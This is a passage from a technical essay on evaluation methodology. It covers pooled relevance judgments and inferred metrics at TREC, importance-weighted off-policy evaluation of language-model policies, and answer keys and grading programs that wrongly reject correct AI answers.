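| How documents were chosen | Tau, MAP | Largest drop, MAP | Tau, P@10 | Largest drop, P@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.980 | 2 places | 0.937 | 11 places |
| Random sample | 0.961 | 7 places | 0.999 | 1 place |

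The bandit did better on MAP and much worse on P@10. Topic 389 is an example of how it can go wrong. The topic had 324 known relevant documents, more than the average budget, and one run had 98 of them in its top 100. The bandit kept choosing documents from this run, which supplied a third of the relevant documents in the selected set. Other runs also had relevant documents, but the budget ran out before the bandit reached many of them, and zero-filling counted those as not relevant. Overlap between runs couldn't correct this, because 45 percent of the topic's known relevant documents each came from only one contributor.

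Voorhees concludes that people building a collection should aim for an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than the largest possible one. Suppose two systems each return ten relevant documents, with none in common. If assessors find all ten from the first system and two from the second, they have 12 relevant documents, but the systems get unequal P@10 scores of 1.0 and 0.2. If they find four from each, they have only eight relevant documents and both scores are too low, but the systems correctly tie at 0.4.

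Bandit selection is therefore risky when a topic has many relevant documents relative to its budget, and evaluators can't tell whether it does until they have judged a good part of the pool. Voorhees recommends keeping some of the budget for quality control. The budget is also hard to manage in practice, because several assessors working at different speeds share it, and when they should stop judging each topic depends on what they find.

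### What overlap saves

In TREC-8, each of the 71 pooled runs contributed its top 100 documents for each of 50 topics, for a total of 355,000 entries. Assessors made only 86,830 judgments because one judgment on a document for a topic counted for every run that returned it. Each judgment covered about four entries on average. At thirty seconds per judgment, this overlap cut the work from about 2,960 hours to about 720.

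Suppose 71 language models each write 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. Unless the answers are very short, almost all 355,000 responses will be different, so very few judgments can be reused. With 86,830 judgments, an evaluator could judge about 24 responses per model for each prompt, or all 100 responses to each prompt from about 17 of the models.

A reward model can recover part of the saving by applying what it learns from one response to similar ones. But this saves work only where its predictions are accurate, so evaluators still need to judge some of a new policy's responses to check those predictions.

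Pool depth also means something different for language models, because independent samples from a policy aren't ranked. A search system lists the documents it scores highest first, so deeper ranks usually contain fewer relevant documents, but the hundredth sample from a policy is on average as good as the first. Taking more samples from one policy shows more of the responses it can produce, including rare ones, but is a poor substitute for sampling another policy that writes differently.

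### Dividing a labelling budget for preference data

A developer collecting preference data has to choose how many prompts to use, how many responses to collect for each prompt and which models should write the responses. The search experiments offer some guidance, but they don't measure how these choices affect a reward model.

Suppose labellers have time to read 12,000 responses and rank all the responses to each prompt.

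| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Preference pairs | Independent reward differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 42,000 | 10,500 |

Longer rankings produce many more pairs, but much of the information in them repeats. Four responses form six pairs, but three of the differences in reward determine the other three. If the total number of responses is fixed, going from two per prompt to eight multiplies the pairs by seven but the independent differences by only 1.75, and it cuts the number of prompts to a quarter. Counting pairs therefore exaggerates the size of a dataset built from long rankings. Ranking eight responses may also take more effort than reading them once, and the table doesn't include that extra effort.

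The best number of responses per prompt depends partly on what a new prompt costs. If the goal is to estimate one policy's average quality, a standard result for two-stage samples gives it as

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

c_p is the time needed to write or read a prompt, and c_r is the time needed to judge a response. σ_w² is the variance in quality among responses to the same prompt, and σ_b² is the variance in average quality across prompts. In the 2007 Million Query track, a topic took 300 seconds to write and a judgment took 21. If the two variances were equal, m would be about 3.8. If they were equal but a ready-made prompt took 10 seconds to read and a response took 60 seconds to judge, m would be about 0.4, so the developer should judge one response per prompt and use as many prompts as possible. A preference needs at least two responses, but the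 same reasoning favours many prompts with short rankings when prompts take little time. The recommendation of 30 to 60 judgments per query shouldn't carry over directly, because it depends on the time needed to write topics and on the need to find relevant documents in a ranking.

Choosing source models involves a similar trade-off. If 6,000 two-response comparisons are split evenly, five models get 600 for each of their ten pairings, while twenty models get about 32 for each of their 190. The smaller set is better for finding the best of the five models. For a reward model that will score future policies, the search findings support using the larger set, provided the models really differ. Twenty versions of one model could leave the same gaps in the judged sample as many runs from one search team. The AQUAINT runs were similarly alike in that they tended to retrieve documents with title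 words.

When there aren't enough outside systems, evaluators can create some variety themselves. In *The Wisdom of the Rankers*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro built pools without participating teams by running 72 standard ranking methods on several wordings of each query. They report that this can produce high-quality collections, and cite earlier work showing that different wordings change the results as much as different ranking methods. All 72 methods rely on matching words, though, so the pools may miss documents that a neural system would find. A developer could also vary a model's responses by rewording prompts or changing its instructions, but the responses would still come from the same model.

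Adaptive labelling can repeat the problem with topic 389. If a developer keeps sending labellers responses from whichever model is winning, the dataset will contain many good responses of one kind and few of any other, so the reward model will have less evidence about equally good responses written differently. Guaranteeing each source model a share of the labels would limit this, but NIST's 2017 collection suggests that a small share may not be enough.

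Developers could test these inferences with the rotating design from the 2009 Million Query track. They would collect judgments on responses from several families of models, then train reward models on datasets with the same number of labels but different numbers of prompts, responses per prompt and source families. For each prompt, they would withhold some families' judgments from training and use them only to check the reward model's scores. Withholding whole families matters for the same reason as removing whole teams in the search experiments. Developers should report the error for each withheld family separately.

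## Estimating scores from a random sample of judgments

On topic 389, bandit selection chose too few documents for judging from some runs, and zero-filling then lowered those runs' scores. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing documents at random and recording each one's chance of selection, because the judged documents can then represent the unjudged ones. An *inferred metric* uses such a sample to estimate the score that full judgments would have given. AI researchers have tried a related method to score new policies from old judgments, with much less success.

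### Weighting a random sample

Aslam and Pavlu compare judging documents with election polling in *A Practical Sampling Strategy for Efficient Retrieval Evaluation*. In their example, 250 of a system's top 1,000 documents are relevant, so its precision is 0.25. If an assessor judges a random 50 of these documents, the precision estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of 0.12. With 500 judgments, the margin is 0.038.

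An evaluator can get a better estimate by drawing documents from the top 500 three times as often as from the bottom 500, since relevant documents are usually near the top. A plain average would then be too high, so the evaluator divides each top-half result by 1.5 and each bottom-half result by 0.5, their sampling rates relative to an even sample. The margin for 500 judgments falls to 0.028 if all 250 relevant documents are in the top half, and rises to about 0.058 if they are all in the bottom half. The estimate is right on average in both cases, so a wrong guess about where the relevant documents are only makes it noisier.

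This correction is called *inverse-probability weighting*. If a document had a probability π of entering the sample, it counts as 1/π documents, so one with a 10 percent chance stands for ten. To average some value v over a group of unknown size, the evaluator estimates both the total and the size of the group:

$$\hat{X} = \frac{\sum_k v_k/\pi_k}{\sum_k 1/\pi_k}$$

The sums run over the sampled items. Average precision needs this form because the number of relevant documents, R, is unknown until someone judges the whole pool.

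### Inferred average precision

The simplest inferred metric is *inferred average precision* (infAP), for which every document in the pool has the same chance of selection. Yilmaz and Aslam derive it by describing average precision as the expected result of a random experiment:

1. Pick one of the topic's relevant documents at random, and let k be its rank in the system's list.
2. Pick a rank at random from 1 to k.
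3. Output 1 if the document at that rank is relevant, and 0 if it is not.

If the system did not return the document from step 1, the output is 0. Steps 2 and 3 give, on average, the precision at rank k, and step 1 averages this over the relevant documents. The expected output is therefore the average precision.

With a random sample of judgments, the evaluator can estimate the result of each step. The judged relevant documents are a random sample of the pool's relevant documents, so averaging over them replaces step 1. For a relevant document at rank k, step 2 picks that same document with probability 1/k, and the output is then 1. Otherwise it picks one of the k − 1 documents above. Let d be the number of those that are in the pool, and let r and n be the numbers that assessors judged relevant and nonrelevant. The estimated precision at rank k is

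$$\frac{1}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\left(\frac{d}{k-1}\cdot\frac{r+\varepsilon}{r+n+2\varepsilon}\right)$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero when nobody has judged any document above rank k. The last fraction then equals one half.

Suppose a system returns these five documents, and assessors also found one relevant document that it did not return.

| Rank | In the pool | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
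| 1 | Yes | None |
| 2 | Yes | Relevant |
| 3 | Yes | Nonrelevant |
| 4 | No | None |
| 5 | Yes | Relevant |

At rank 2, the only document above is unjudged, so the estimated precision is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.75. At rank 5, three of the four documents above are in the pool, and assessors judged one of them relevant and one nonrelevant. The estimate is 1/5 + 3/5 × 1/2, or 0.5. The missing document adds 0, so infAP is (0.75 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.42, compared with 0.30 under zero-filling.

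Yilmaz and Aslam tested infAP on TREC-8 by keeping a random share of the judgments and comparing each run's estimate with its MAP under all the judgments. They did the same for bpref, which uses only judged documents. The table gives root mean square errors, which measure the typical difference.

| Judgments kept | Error, infAP | Error, bpref | Tau, infAP | Tau, bpref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
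| 10% | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The large difference in error makes bpref look a little worse than it is, because bpref was not designed to equal average precision. infAP ranked systems only slightly better than bpref did. Its main advantage is that its scores stay on the familiar scale of average precision. But an error of 0.046 is twice the difference between BM25 and BM25 with RM3 on TREC-8, so 5 percent of the judgments may be too few to distinguish systems whose scores are that close.

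An evaluator can also calculate how much the estimate varies by chance. *Building Reliable Test and Training Collections in Information Retrieval* (Kanoulas, 2009) adds up two sources of random error: which relevant documents enter the sample, and which of the documents ranked above them do. In 100 repeated samples from TREC-8, the variation in the estimates was consistent with the theory for about 90 percent of the systems. The resulting confidence intervals include only the error from sampling the pool, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the pool contained most of the relevant documents.

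### Judging some parts of the pool more thoroughly

TREC's 2006 Terabyte track collected two sets of judgments, one on every document in a depth-50 pool and one on a random sample. Because infAP requires a uniform random sample, the organisers computed it from the random sample alone. Kanoulas describes an extension, xinfAP, that can use both sets. The evaluator divides the pool into groups called *strata*, samples each at its own rate and weights the results to account for the different rates.

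Suppose the first stratum has 20 documents, and assessors judge all of them and find ten relevant. The second has 200 documents, and assessors judge 20 at random and find two relevant. Each document sampled from the second stratum stands for ten, so the estimated number of relevant documents is 10 + 20, or 30. If the average estimated precision is 0.6 at the first stratum's relevant documents and 0.3 at the second's, then

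$$xinfAP = \frac{10}{30}\times 0.6+\frac{20}{30}\times 0.3 = 0.4$$

A plain average over the 12 relevant documents would give 0.55, because it underweights the sparsely judged stratum. The weighted method also works for nDCG. The evaluator estimates how many documents of each grade exist, uses those numbers to calculate the gain of the best possible ranking, and divides the system's estimated gain by it. The division adds a small bias, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

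In a test on TREC-8, Kanoulas combined a complete depth-5 pool with an equal number of random judgments, which together made up 12.7 percent of the full set. The estimates had a typical error of 0.013 for both contributing and non-contributing systems, with a tau of 0.93 and 0.87 respectively. Kanoulas concluded that the measure was reliable for systems that had not helped to build the sample. However, the estimates were compared with TREC-8's own zero-filled scores, so the test shows only that a sample can reproduce those scores, which may have been unfair to the non-contributing systems.

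How well this works depends on the choice of strata. *The Effect of Sampling Strategy on Inferred Measures* (Voorhees, 2014) compared designs by how accurately they identified the pairs of systems that differed significantly. Designs that included a complete top-10 pool produced better collections and also allowed researchers to compute P@10 directly. Using the whole judging budget for ordinary pooling was competitive but not the best, because it could not identify the topics with many relevant documents.

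Adding a deep stratum with very few judgments was a poor choice, and a simple example suggests why. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 documents in a stratum are relevant, and assessors judge ten at random. They have about an 82 percent chance of finding no relevant documents, which gives an estimate of zero. If they find one, the estimate is 100. The estimates would average 20 over many samples, but an evaluator has only one sample, and the estimate from it will always be far from 20.

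### Documents with no chance of selection

A document that had no chance of selection can't have a weight, since the weight would be one divided by zero. Inferred average precision assumes that such documents are nonrelevant. Yilmaz and Aslam's derivation separates the documents above rank k into those in the pool and those outside it, and the ones outside have an expected precision of 0. That is why the estimate for rank 5 in the example used three documents instead of four. If the document at rank 4 had been in the pool but unjudged, the estimated precision at rank 5 would have been 0.6 instead of 0.5, and infAP would have been 0.45. Step 1 of the experiment also never picks a relevant document from outside the pool.

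So infAP estimates the zero-filled score. As assessors judge more of the pool, the estimate approaches the average precision that TREC would have reported, including any bias against new systems. For example, if Buckley's AQUAINT run had not contributed to the pool, judging a random sample of that pool would have found none of the run's 405 unique relevant documents. Fröbe and colleagues also write that inferred measures do not really work for later systems that did not contribute to the pool, because the probability of selecting their new documents can be undefined.

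One solution is to give every document in the collection some chance of being judged. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues, 2016) proposes choosing documents mostly by their expected usefulness for the current comparison, but adding a small constant to every document's selection probability. The estimates are then unbiased for any system, as long as the evaluator records the probabilities and the measure is a sum over documents, such as precision or DCG. A larger constant makes the judgments easier to reuse for new systems but less efficient for comparing the present ones.

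Sampling from the whole collection makes the estimates very noisy. Suppose an evaluator spends 100 judgments per topic on documents drawn uniformly from TREC-8's 525,000, and 50 relevant documents lie outside the pool. The chance of finding one of them is about 1 percent, and it would then count as 5,250 documents. A system that returned all 50 would almost always get no credit for them and would rarely get far too much. Random sampling therefore works well for judging part of a good pool, but using it to make up for a poor pool takes a great many judgments.

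### Importance weights for policies

The same reasoning applies to *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how good a new policy is from judgments on an old policy's responses. The method multiplies each old judgment by an *importance weight*, the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$\hat{V}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,s_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_{new}(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{old}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

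Suppose an old policy gives short answers 80 percent of the time and detailed ones 20 percent, while a new policy gives them 40 and 60 percent of the time. Within each kind, the two policies give the same answers. Judges score short answers 0.5 and detailed ones 0.9, so the old policy's average is 0.58. To estimate the new policy's average from the old policy's answers, each score is weighted by the new policy's frequency for that kind of answer divided by the old policy's. The weights are 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, for short answers and 0.6/0.2, or 3, for detailed ones. In a sample of 80 short and 20 detailed answers from the old policy, the weighted average is (80 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 20 × 3 × 0.9)/100, or 0.74, which is the new policy's true average.

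*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) states the condition for this to work, called *overlap*: the old policy must have a positive probability of producing every response that the new one can produce. Search pools often violate this condition because some documents have no chance of being judged. Language models usually satisfy it in theory, because they give almost any text a positive probability unless the developer cuts off unlikely choices during sampling. But a response with a probability of one in a trillion will not appear in any realistic sample.

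Computing the weights also requires knowing how the old responses came about. If users choose which model to ask, they may send harder questions to the stronger one, which will lower its scores. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) notes that standard off-policy methods assume that adjusting for the recorded context removes this bias.

### Why long responses give extreme weights

A language model writes a response as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities, so the importance weight is the product of the tokens' probability ratios. If the new policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5 percent more probable than the old policy does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it makes each token 5 percent less probable, the weight is about 0.00004.

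When the overlap condition holds, the weights average 1 over the old policy's responses. Responses with a weight of 17,000 can therefore make up at most one in 17,000 of what the old policy writes. A sample of 1,000 of its responses will probably contain none, so if the new policy mostly writes such responses, the estimate will probably be far too low. If the sample does contain one and its score is 1, it alone adds 17 to an estimate that should lie between 0 and 1. The method is unbiased because these rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

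*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses a common measure of this problem, the *effective sample size*:

$$ESS=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of responses when all weights are the same. If 999 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 17,000, it is about 1.1.

Differences that go both ways cause the same problem. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical ratio is off by about 10 percent. The effective share of a large sample is then about e^(−0.01T) for responses of T tokens, which is 13.5 percent at 200 tokens and 0.005 percent at 1,000. Collecting more judgments can't keep up, because each extra 100 tokens multiplies the necessary sample by 2.7.

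### Clipping, normalizing and doubly robust estimates

*Clipping* limits each weight to a maximum, such as 50. This keeps any single response from dominating the estimate, but it introduces bias because the responses most typical of the new policy count for too little. *Self-normalizing* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of responses, which keeps the estimate within the range of the scores. But it doesn't restore the lost information, so when one weight is much larger than the rest, the estimate is close to that single response's score.

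Some training methods take the geometric mean of the token ratios so that longer responses don't get more extreme weights. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this causes a bias that depends on length. With a ratio of 1.05 per token, the correct weight is 2.65 for 20 tokens and about 17,000 for 200, but the geometric mean is 1.05 for both. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) describes how researchers can sometimes treat each position in a ranking separately, so a weight doesn't have to depend on the whole list. Text is harder to divide because one wrong step can spoil an entire answer.

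A *doubly robust* estimate combines weights with a learned judge. The judge first scores new responses from the new policy. The evaluator then uses the old judgments to estimate the judge's average error and adds the correction:

$$\hat{V}_{DR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{s}(\tilde{y}_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\bigl(s_i-\hat{s}(y_i)\bigr)$$

Here ŝ is the learned judge's prediction, the first sum covers N new responses, and the second covers n old ones. Suppose the judge predicts 0.6 for every answer in the earlier example, so its average for the new policy is also 0.6. Its predictions are 0.1 too high for short answers and 0.3 too low for detailed ones, so the weighted correction is (80 × 0.5 × −0.1 + 20 × 3 × 0.3)/100, or 0.14. The total is 0.74, the correct value.

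The name refers to the two ways the estimate can succeed. Correct weights remove the judge's error on average, and if the judge is correct, there is no error to remove. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong. *Prediction-powered inference* is a simpler version that sets every weight to 1, which assumes the judge makes the same average error on old and new responses. In the example it gives 0.58, the old policy's average.

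*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes doubly robust estimates as a default choice in many studies, but adds that controlling the weights is often not enough when the number of possible actions is very large. Free text has more possible actions than almost any other case. Developers can also use importance weights to retrain the judge, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes.

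### Tests on language models

Importance weights are easiest to manage when a policy chooses among a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied them to a coaching chatbot's choice of tool and style in a small pilot, but not to the wording of its replies. The researchers clipped the weights at 50, and at most 0.29 percent of them reached that limit.

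The results were very different for whole responses. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) collected five policies' responses to 4,961 prompts. The old policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The others were a second copy of it, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B and a deliberately unhelpful policy. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. A much cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, also scored every response, and the researchers used some of the reference scores to correct its scale. They checked how often each method ranked a pair of policies correctly.

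| Method | Needs new responses | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalized weights | No | 37.4% |
| Stabilized weights | No | 46.5% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Yes | 79.1% |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights | Yes | 94.1% |
| Corrected cheap judge, no weights | Yes | 94.4% |

For the three policies that really differed from the old one, the effective sample size was below 1 percent of the responses. The researchers smoothed the weights to vary less, and these stabilized weights raised it to between 82 and 95 percent. They still ranked policies no better than guessing, which would get 50 percent. An effective sample size of 95 percent means that the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate stays close to the old policy's average whichever new policy it is meant to describe. The typical error was only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because the policies in that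 calculation, which left out the unhelpful one, were about equally good.

Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage, but by their own formula it explains only part of the problem. They measure coverage as the share of old responses that are typical of the new policy. A response counts as typical if its average log-probability per token under the new policy reaches a threshold that 90 percent of that policy's own responses meet. Coverage was between 19 and 49 percent for the three new policies, and the researchers recommend at least 70 percent before relying on old responses. The policy with different instructions had the best coverage, 49 percent, which would increase the standard error by a factor of about 1.3. The full factor was 60, so most of the increase came from differences in how often the old and new policies wrote particular responses within the typical range. High coverage is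 therefore necessary but may not be enough.

The second copy of the old model should have had an effective sample size near 100 percent but had 26 percent, apparently because the service that computed the probabilities was not fully consistent. Landesberg and Narayan couldn't separate the effect of errors in the probabilities from that of poor overlap. They also report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let outsiders compute the probability of a given response under their chat models, so exact weights were unavailable for many of the policies people most want to evaluate.

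Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) try to do without response probabilities in *OTROPE*. Their method converts each prompt and response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then weights the old responses so that they lie as close as possible to the new ones, and uses these weights to correct a learned judge. An old response can be useful if it resembles a new one, even if the new policy would never write that exact text.

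They tested it on human preferences from RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. The task was to estimate how often a model's responses beat those of a group of opponents. The table gives the average error in the estimated win rate when the judge was a combination of small models.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RewardBench 2 | GPT-4, Chatbot Arena | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Chatbot Arena |
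|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights alone | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

Importance weights alone were useless here, though Xiang and colleagues had to approximate them with a classifier because they didn't have the true probabilities. Their own method did best in every column, but its errors on RewardBench 2 varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.077. Also, a win rate that is off by 0.05 or 0.10 is not accurate enough for choosing between two similar models.

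The method still needs overlap, now between embeddings instead of exact texts. It also assumes that the judge makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. If a policy writes in a new way, the nearest judged responses may be far away, but the weights will still add up to 1. Two mathematical proofs can also have nearly the same embedding even when only one is correct.

Best-of-N sampling is a useful special case because its weights don't depend on the length of the response. If a response's reward is higher than that of a share q of the old policy's responses, best-of-N makes it about Nq^(N−1) times as likely. For large N, the effective sample size is about 2/N of the actual one, or 31 out of 3,973 prompts when N is 256. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports a similar figure, about 25, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,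 and about 10 when N is 512. So even when the weights are known exactly, a few old judgments determine the score of a strongly selected policy. Estimates that relied on the reward model alone also did badly, and with two separately trained reward models, their confidence intervals never contained the true value.

### Checking the weights and adding new responses

Developers can compute the effective sample size as a check before they trust an estimate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested such checks in 540 settings that did not involve language models. Weighted estimates were off by more than 10 percent in 8 percent of the settings when the old policy's choices agreed with the new one's, and in up to 32 percent when they did not. Errors tended to be larger when the effective sample size was low, but the correlation was only −0.41. A high effective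 sample size can also be falsely reassuring, as it was with Landesberg and Narayan's stabilized weights.

It is better to plan for reuse when collecting the judgments. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) emphasises that, with a limited sample, the choice of sampling probabilities greatly affects bias and variance. Schnabel and colleagues show how to combine judgments from several sources by dividing by the average probability across the sources instead of the probability under one of them. For language models, an evaluator can therefore pool judged responses from a varied set of models, provided the evaluator can compute every response's probability under every model.

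The same formula can limit the weights if the evaluator adds some responses from the new policy. If the new responses make up a tenth of the sample, no weight can exceed 10, because the denominator is at least a tenth of the numerator. But when responses are long and the policies differ, the new responses get weights near 10 and the old ones get weights near 0. With 900 old judgments and 100 new ones, the estimate nearly equals the plain average of the 100 new ones.

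## Answer keys, tests and rubrics that reject correct AI outputs

With most AI benchmarks, evaluators check each new response against a stored reference answer, a set of tests or a list of criteria, instead of reweighting old judgments. They count a response as wrong if it fails this check, just as zero-filling counts unjudged search results as irrelevant. A model therefore loses points for correct answers in a form the evaluators didn't foresee.

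### Answer patterns at TREC

TREC's question-answering judgments could not be reused for new runs. Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, explain that answers, unlike documents, have no identifiers that let a program recognise which ones have been judged. NIST's *Question Answering Collections* adds that a program can't easily tell whether a difference in wording affects correctness.

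NIST's partial solution was a set of *answer patterns*. For a question about the volcano that destroyed Pompeii, a pattern might accept "Vesuvius" with or without "Mount" in front. Researchers soon used the patterns to score new systems, which NIST had not intended. *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005) tested whether this worked. TREC required a supporting document with each answer, so researchers scored answers in two ways. The lenient score required only that the answer match a pattern, while the strict score also required the document to be on a list of documents known to support the answer.

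The lenient score gave credit for lucky matches. One question asked for the first black heavyweight champion, Jack Johnson, and a pattern would accept his name even from an article that mentioned him only in passing, in a sentence about Joe Louis. The strict score rejected correct answers. Lin tested it on answers that a person had found by hand for 100 questions, which should have scored close to 1.0 but scored 0.53.

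Lin then removed each team's documents from the list and rescored its runs, much as in the leave-out-uniques test. The best run of 2003 fell from 0.649 to 0.446, which moved it from first place to seventh. Each system had returned only one answer per question, so the pool depth was one. The patterns still covered the removed team's wording because Lin left them unchanged, so a team that had not taken part could have lost even more.

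Lin also removed runs in pairs to test whether errors cancel between two new systems, and they did not reliably do so. On the 2003 questions, 49 pairs whose official scores differed by more than 0.05 came out in the wrong order, compared with 13 when the runs' documents stayed on the list.

Lin and Katz (2006) built a reusable collection by hand instead. But even a careful search for a known answer can miss documents that support it. Lin gives the example of an article from Thursday, January 20, 1994, which says that Friday is the 70th anniversary of Lenin's death. The article supports the answer January 21, 1924 without containing that date.

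### When wrongly rejected answers change a ranking

Let q be the share of a system's responses that are correct, a the share of its correct responses that the key rejects, and b the share of its incorrect responses that the key accepts. The measured score is

$$(1-a)\,q + b\,(1-q)$$

If a and b are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, the scores are wrong but still rank the systems correctly. The differences between systems are multiplied by 1 − a − b, so a benchmark with many errors needs more questions to tell two systems apart.

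The ranking of two systems can change if the rate at which the key rejects correct answers (a) or accepts wrong ones (b) differs between them. Suppose the key accepts no wrong answers, and one system is right 80 percent of the time and another 60 percent. If the key rejects 30 percent of the better system's correct answers and 5 percent of the other's, the better system scores 0.56 and the other 0.57. An audit should therefore report a and b for each system, because an average over all systems can't show whether such differences changed the ranking.

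### Re-judging answers that the key marked wrong

In the 2020 EfficientQA competition, systems answered questions that people had typed into Google. The key had up to five reference answers per question, and a program accepted only exact matches after minor clean-up. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports that three people rated the answers of eight leading systems. They judged 13 percent of the unmatched answers definitely correct. Among 50 sampled questions with such answers, the most common reason for the mismatch was a trivial difference in wording, such as "around 930 BCE" instead of "about 930 BCE".

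All eight systems scored 6 to 13 percentage points higher when people judged their answers than when they were graded against the answer key, and only two neighbouring pairs in the ranking changed places. One of these changes decided the winner among systems smaller than 500 megabytes. Under the answer key, a system from University College London and Facebook beat one from the Korean company Naver by 33.4 to 32.1 percent, but people put Naver's ahead by 42.2 to 39.4. The London and Facebook system looked up stored answers in a database that included the dataset from which the competition took its format, so its answers probably resembled the key's more closely. These scores imply that the key rejected roughly 15 percent of that system's correct answers and 24 percent of Naver's.

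The differences grew when language models began to write answers in full sentences. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from the same dataset. Two people judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, and a third settled disagreements. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

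| System | Accuracy by key | Accuracy by people | Correct answers the key rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | 82% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | 55% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 27% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 22% |

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model, and the other systems in the table search Wikipedia for an answer. People judged InstructGPT without examples to be exactly as accurate as R2-D2, but its score by the key was less than a quarter of R2-D2's. With 64 sample questions and answers in its prompt, InstructGPT ranked eleventh by the key and first by human judgment. The two InstructGPT rows describe the same model, and they differ by 21 points by the key but only 4 by human judgment, so much of the 21-point gap must come from the form of the answers.

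The answer key's ranking of all 12 systems agreed only weakly with people's ranking (tau = 0.23). For the ten systems other than InstructGPT, the published scores give a tau of about 0.66. The key was therefore useless for judging a new kind of system like InstructGPT, and it was only a mediocre guide to the kind researchers already had.

Kamalloo and colleagues also used TREC's old answer patterns to score systems on 444 questions from that track. The patterns were more lenient than exact matching, but still underrated seven newer systems by 9.9 points on average. They ranked a 2002 system above all seven, including both versions of InstructGPT, which people rated 2 to 3 points higher than the 2002 system. NIST had compiled such patterns from the answers of participating systems, so they drew on the 2002 system's answers but not on those of the newer systems.

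How much an answer key distorts a ranking also depends on the questions. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared answer-key matching with human judgment for five systems on two datasets. On Natural Questions, which is made up of Google queries, all five systems changed rank when humans judged the answers. On TriviaQA, no system gained more than 5 points under human judgment, and the order stayed the same.

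### Keys for harder questions

These systems are now old, but newer answer keys have similar faults. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six benchmarks. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of its questions on every attempt in one set of runs. The physicists blamed the model for eight of these failures, the grading for four, and a faulty question or reference answer for the other 86.

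Most of the problems with a benchmark called PHYBench came from grading. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. These expressions are equal, but the grading program gave no credit because it compared how the formulas were written.

| Model | PHYBench score before the audit | After |
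|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.5% | 90.2% |

The faulty evaluation had made one of three nearly equal models look clearly best and another clearly worst. On the three benchmarks that experts had written, scores rose by at least 24 points but the order of these models did not change. The new order on PHYBench is uncertain because the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. They removed the faulty ones, but faulty questions that only the other models failed stayed in, which could favour GPT-5.6-Sol. The scores before and after also cover different sets of questions.

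A wrong reference answer is worse than a missing one because it also rewards mistakes. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) describes a case where twelve models reported the correct value and scored 49.82 percent, while two that repeated an error from a published solution scored 100 percent. Another fault in how the benchmark handled units lowered every model's score by between 0.05 and 2.62 points. A fault that lowers every score is less likely to change a ranking, though a difference of 2.6 points can still matter between models with similar scores.

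Sometimes the grading program can't find the answer in the response. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a text-matching rule could read only 44 percent of the answers that Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, gave on a test of truthfulness. The other 56 percent counted as wrong by default. A model that followed the expected format would have lost no points for this reason.

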